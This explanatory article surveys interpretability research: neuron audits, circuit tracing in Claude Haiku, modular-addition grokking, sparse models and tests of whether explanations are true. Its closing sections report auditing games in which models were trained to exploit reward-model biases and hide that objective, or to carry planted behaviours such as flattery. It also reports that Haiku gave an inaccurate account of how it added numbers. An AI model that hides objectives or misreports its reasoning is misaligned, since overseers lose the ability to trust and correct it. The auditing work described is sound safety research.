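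A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activation. The neurons that Geva and colleagues studied could only have activations of zero or above. Most current language models use a design with two keys, *k*₁ and *k*₂:

activation = *g*(*x* · *k*₁) × (*x* · *k*₂)

The function *g* acts as a gate. Its output is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, and roughly equal to its input when the input is large and positive. The second factor can have either sign. If the gate gives 2 and the second factor is 3, the activation is 6, and the neuron adds six times its value to the model's running total. If the second factor is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. The text that makes a neuron's activation positive can be quite different from the text that makes it negative.

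The audit therefore counts a neuron with one job at its positive end and another at its negative end as two clean poles. Even if 90% of poles are clean, the share of neurons that are clean at both poles could be lower. It would be 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if a neuron's two poles were independent.

Many reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the source of that figure, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI. Researchers gave GPT-4 text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on some text, and a program compared the predictions with the real activations. The explanation captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%.

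A low score in this test could mean that a neuron had no single clear meaning, or that GPT-4 had explained it badly. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that GPT-4's scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. The 1.7% and 90% figures also came from different models, explainers, units and definitions of success, so they are not directly comparable, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out.

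A better comparison uses the same model. Cammarata used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Since the network is the same, the tools have clearly improved a great deal. But "one main meaning" is an easier standard to meet than predicting half of the variation in a neuron's activations, so some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from the change of standard.

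Cammarata himself cautions that the percentages depend on where the auditors set the threshold for weak activations, how deep in the network they look and what they count as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly on Donald Trump and weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One audit listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the sets of neurons Cammarata has examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only their strong activations, but these samples were small. He included an overall score only because early readers wanted a number.

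### How loosely can "one job" be defined?

An OpenAI employee predicted that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability researchers thought it was good but less important than that. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*). Nanda thinks that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

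The "do it yourself" neuron shows why they disagree. Cammarata wants to know why different things share a neuron, and this one's history gives a reason. Someone monitoring the model wants to know what the neuron's activity means now, and would still have to check whether the text contained "iy" or a phrase about home repairs. The neuron is ambiguous but not arbitrary, and the 90% figure doesn't distinguish between the two very well.

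How many neurons have a single meaning depends partly on whose concepts we use to count. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a LessWrong post about the neurons of GPT-2 XL, imagines a culture with separate concepts for a gate that people walk through and a gate for vehicles. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" would seem to have two meanings, although English speakers hear one. We can avoid some of this argument by asking whether a description of a neuron predicts when it will be active and what happens when someone switches it off.

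Nanda also doubts that descriptions of neurons could ever explain a model completely. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might combine with one that represents socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The worry is reasonable given the numbers involved. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, but its neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. If 2–4% of poles remain unexplained, that is 20,000 to 40,000 in every million. Good descriptions of most neurons would help explain what a model did, but would not by themselves show that it will never do a particular thing.

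Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved clue limits the possible answers to the others. He thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts relevant to deception, but he calls it highly speculative to suggest that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

### Testing neurons by switching them off

When the essay appeared, critics were waiting for the technical paper Cammarata had promised. Goodfire published it, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and mostly replaces the question of whether a neuron has one meaning with questions that experiments can answer.

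They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed a token, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which lowers the probability it gives to the right token by about 6% on average. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on them, although an effect that is small on average could still be large on a few unusual inputs.

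Next they traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the ones the second model predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture most, but not all, of what a neuron does when it is strongly active.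 Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemantic neurons as widespread, and built a system of several AI agents to explain them. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that accounting for a model's behaviour on a task takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

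Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose papers had done most to popularise sparse autoencoders. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

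Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, so this figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as methods that need training when used to change a model's behaviour.

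Their results also bear on why editing facts proved so difficult. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in many layers. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many parts of a model even though each part can be understood on its own, and researchers have to find out how those parts work together to understand the model's answer.

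## Can the steps behind an answer be traced?

Explaining a model's answer requires knowing how the model's parts affect one another, not just what each part responds to. Researchers have worked out these interactions almost completely for a few small networks, and for fragments of what commercial models do.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-known success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer model to add modulo 113. The model received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give their sum, minus 113 if the sum was over 112. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A clock adds modulo 12 in the same way, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

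The training examples covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could also answer the other pairs. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined the model's parameters and found that it had learned to add by rotation.

On an ordinary clock face, 8 o'clock is 240° clockwise from the top and 6 o'clock is 180°. Turning a hand through both angles gives 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. A network has no hand to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, the cosine and the sine, and combine two angles with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

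cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8 o'clock, and −1 and 0 for 6 o'clock. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the clock, 2 o'clock scores 1, 3 o'clock scores 0.87 and 8 o'clock scores −1. On a dial with 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the ones next to it 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five dials. On dial *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of *k* × *a* × 360°/113, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about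 −2.

Repeating patterns in the activations had suggested this account, but some other method might have produced them as a side effect, so the researchers tested the account by intervening on the network. When they removed any one of the five dials from the network's output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five dials, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy did not change.

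The explanation also accounted for grokking. The rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still getting new pairs wrong. Its accuracy on those pairs then jumped as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could follow this process but could not predict when the jump would come.

This network has over 200,000 parameters but was easier to explain than ARC's network with 432, probably because nearly all of it does the same regular calculation. ARC also set a stricter standard. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method in a model that produces images, but networks can learn other methods for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training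 settings led to different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a single task, and thought that explaining larger models would require automated methods.

### Tracing a single prompt

A commercial model does too many things for anyone to explain it whole in this way, so researchers at Anthropic instead tried to find the steps that led from one prompt to one word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time.

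The researchers first built a replacement model, a copy of Haiku in which 30 million features replace the neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which, unlike a sparse autoencoder, learns to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and every later layer.

For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add correction terms that make the replacement's numbers match the original's exactly. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one position to another.

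With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that second feature. An attribution graph shows all such contributions as arrows running from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

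The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Dallas also had a direct connection to Austin, so a weaker version of the memory explanation was right too.

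Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote the name of a capital. The model named other state capitals instead. When the features that promote a capital were suppressed, the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features would not have produced the capital of California. Tracing the steps this way comes close to following a database query, except that the researchers had to find and name the steps themselves.

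### What is 36 + 59?

The attribution graph for Haiku showed two paths working at the same time when it added 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Schoolchildren instead add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens.

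When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had described the school method without using it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many people's explanations, and imitating these is a different task from getting sums right. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

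The last-digit feature was also active in a list of academic references, where nobody had asked for a sum. It was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and 36 + 1959 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is correct for 9 + 9, which is good evidence that the model had learned a general step in addition rather than a list of sums.

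### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues expected that the language model Haiku, which writes one token at a time, would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted the comparison that begins with "like", which leads naturally to an animal.

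In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the necessary features.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected these three cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how Haiku usually works.

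Attention is the largest gap in the graphs. They show what information moves between positions, but not why the model moves it. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, an important step changes where the model attends, and the graph doesn't show that step. The transcoders may also distort what they do show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, transcoders could represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. This would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step.

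Each graph also takes time to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, but testing it can take longer. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a search for dangerous reasoning would be quite likely to miss it, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

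Other groups have been able to check the method because Anthropic (2025) released its tools for models whose parameters are public. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have collaborated to replicate and extend the results.

### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI tried to avoid needing a replacement model by training models that are simpler inside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most parameters to zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to follow.

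They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on the task below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model did depend on it.

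One circuit, with only 12 parts and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. Later, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model writes.

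Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is high enough. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that the model should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that they had not yet observed is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram.

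When the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits easier to read but makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has 8 billion parameters. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. Even in these sparse models, interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took one researcher about a day.

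Sparse models may still be useful for practice. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of their non-zero parameters could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results from training a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one, so that researchers could study the sparse model in its place.

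### August plus six is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Earlier studies had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so one might have expected the model to move six places around that circle, much as Nanda's network would.

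They showed this by transplanting activations between runs. At layer 18, they took the part of the activations that carries the answer from a run on "6+8=" and put it into a run on a calendar question about August. The model then usually answered "February". When they instead put activations from the August question into a run on an unrelated sum, the model completed the sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Transplants from calendar questions into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

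The same experiment explained some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gives wrong answers to questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers transplanted the activations from questions it had answered wrongly, the right sum (30 for this question) came out 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. This explains why the model gave one answer and not another, which is among the hardest of the five achievements.

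Llama does use circles for the addition itself, but they are circles for numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and several larger numbers, with a circle for each. To add 6 and 8, it solves a small problem on each circle:

- on the circle for 2, 0 + 0 = 0;
- on the circle for 5, 1 + 3 = 4;
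- on the circle for 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4.

The circle for 10 tracks the last digit, as the last-digit path does in Haiku. The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 or 24 but are less precise, and the small circles compensate for this.

Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86%. The same 28 neurons also worked on months, weekdays and hours, and each group of them handled one circle.

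The account still has gaps. The researchers could change the answer by moving a number around its circles only after making the circles ten times larger than they naturally are, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, the step that often goes wrong, and they examined only one model.

### Reading the middle step

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looked for hidden steps in newer and larger models. For every token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of change in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They call the result the Jacobian lens. Comparing the activations at any point with these patterns gives a ranked list of words the model is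 disposed to write, including some it never writes.

For example, while a model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively deeper layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers found another planned rhyme, in which replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light".

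Unlike the Dallas case, this work includes a success rate. The experiment used 50 questions that require an unstated middle step. Replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap also took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, so the pattern for "spider" did not simply contain the number 8.

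However, the lens shows only some of what a model uses. Given a passage in Spanish, a model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The patterns the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Suppressing the strongest of them at many layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected tasks such as multiple-choice tests or judging whether a review is positive.

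The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Its method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives little readable output in the first third of a model's layers. It can identify an intermediate result without showing how the parameters produced it, whereas Feucht and colleagues were able to show this for addition.

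### How much of the work can AI do?

AI already does part of this work by describing what individual neurons and features respond to. In Goodfire's November 2026 study of Qwen neurons, for example, AI agents wrote the descriptions. Haiku's replacement model has 30 million features, too many for people to label by hand, so labeling on that scale requires AI.

There is less evidence that AI can help with the rest of the job, which includes grouping the features, proposing a mechanism and designing an intervention that could prove it wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic mentioned AI help with making sense of circuits only as a possibility. Researchers reported in 2025 that a graph took one to two hours of human work and a sparse circuit took a day, but these times don't show how much agents have sped up the work since. Goodfire wrote in 2026 that it was still working on methods to discover mechanisms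 like Llama's addition module at scale.

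## How can we tell a true explanation of a model from a plausible one?

Most explanations of what happens inside a model are based on recording when a part is active, and on switching that part off or changing it. Neuroscientists use the same methods on brains. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely, to see whether the methods would lead to the right answer.

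### The Donkey Kong transistor

The device was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal.

They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 aren't dedicated to particular games, though a researcher might take some of them for Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits. If Donkey Kong has to carry a 1 while it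 starts up and Pitfall doesn't, breaking the part that carries will stop Donkey Kong but not Pitfall.

Recording the transistors was just as misleading. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a brightness detector in the brain might. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. They also used a statistical method to find which regions of the chip influence each other. It correctly showed that the registers, which are small internal stores, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

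An engineering student would describe the chip as repeatedly fetching an instruction, decoding it, carrying it out and storing the result. None of the methods produced that description, even with a complete recording of every transistor.

Chips and neural networks differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the same methods must fail on language models. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this. For example, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama only sums when they tested the 28 neurons that add. Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are known, and several groups have since done so with neural networks.

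### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a method for finding what a model has learned should do much worse on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. They trained autoencoders on models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family, and on copies of those models with random parameters. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that its activations had no consistent relation to the text.

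For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features, based on text that activated them. Llama then received passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored little better than guessing. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

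Random networks get high scores because they preserve the identity of words. Each time "papers" appears, it enters the network as the same list of numbers, and even random weights turn that list into similar activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "papers" that can be described accurately. In the trained model, one feature responded to phrases about economic development and business. Its description might be no more accurate than the one for "papers", but the feature is more likely to reflect something the model learned.

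Heap and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They used the entropy

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where *p*₁ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on the first token, and so on. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, but in the random ones it generally stayed low. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, only that a high average score is not enough to show that they do.

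Researchers can also test autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in such a test. Heap and colleagues had achieved nearly perfect recovery in their own test, provided the dictionary was large enough and the penalty on active features was neither too weak nor too strong. Recovery evidently depends on the conditions, and researchers can't check it this way in a real model because they have no list of its true features.

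### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Even a method that detects something real may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

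A network with redundant parts can contain several working circuits. Suppose two neurons, *h* and *h*′, each output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the network answers 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* − 2*h*′ − ½ is above zero. When both inputs are 1, the result is −2½, and deleting either neuron raises it only to −½, so the answer is still 0. A researcher who deletes one neuron therefore finds a complete circuit containing the other. Neither circuit describes the whole network, which uses both neurons.

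Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by intervention. When they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network, the two had to give the same answer. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Anthropic ran a similar kind of test when it replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

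The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median network had 38 circuit readings when its hidden layers had two neurons each, and about 910,000 when they had five. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

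These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to tell one method from another, whereas they can test a language model on a huge variety of text. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but say that anyone who believes the problem disappears needs to show why. They also note a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Having several explanations is a problem for someone who claims to have found *the* algorithm inside a network, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

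### Losing to a simpler method

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly in a practical test. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with hard safety problems, it should already do something that simpler methods could not. They tested it on detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals.

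The simpler method was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Training on labelled examples sets a probe's weights, so nobody needs to know what the activations mean. Smith and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt picked at random, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

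Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did worse than the probe on the new prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because such classifiers would ignore quirks of the training set. A single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, but still did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder must have lost some relevant information.

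The features did reveal a flaw in the data. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers looked hard for a strong competing method.

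Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the harmful-prompt experiment was valuable but did not test autoencoders fairly. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a better classifier, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure that it would. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the change of mind did not rest on one experiment. Autoencoders had failed in several practical tasks, and finding uses for them should not have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, particularly for suggesting hypotheses about puzzling behaviour.

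### Models with a planted secret

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a game with four teams in early 2025. The company trained a chatbot to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during some kinds of training, and to hide that it was doing so. One such bias might be a preference for answers that end by recommending a film.

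Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The interpretability work in the game used a sparse autoencoder trained on documents describing the biases. Marks, who helped to run the game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had also worked well. This makes the result weaker evidence for interpretability, because an auditor who can search the training data may not need to look inside the model. But outside auditors usually have no access to that data.

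People can play the same game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were both important to their success. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar one.

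In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3. The model almost never revealed its objective when questioned. But one autoencoder feature was active when it added a needless decimal point, quoted a country's population or recommended a film, which suggested that these habits had a common cause. In the original Llama model, the same feature had responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on a label written for that model could have overlooked the feature.

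The largest test so far gives interpretability a mixed result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The success rates, averaged over all the models, included:

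| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote varied opening text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an intervention meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

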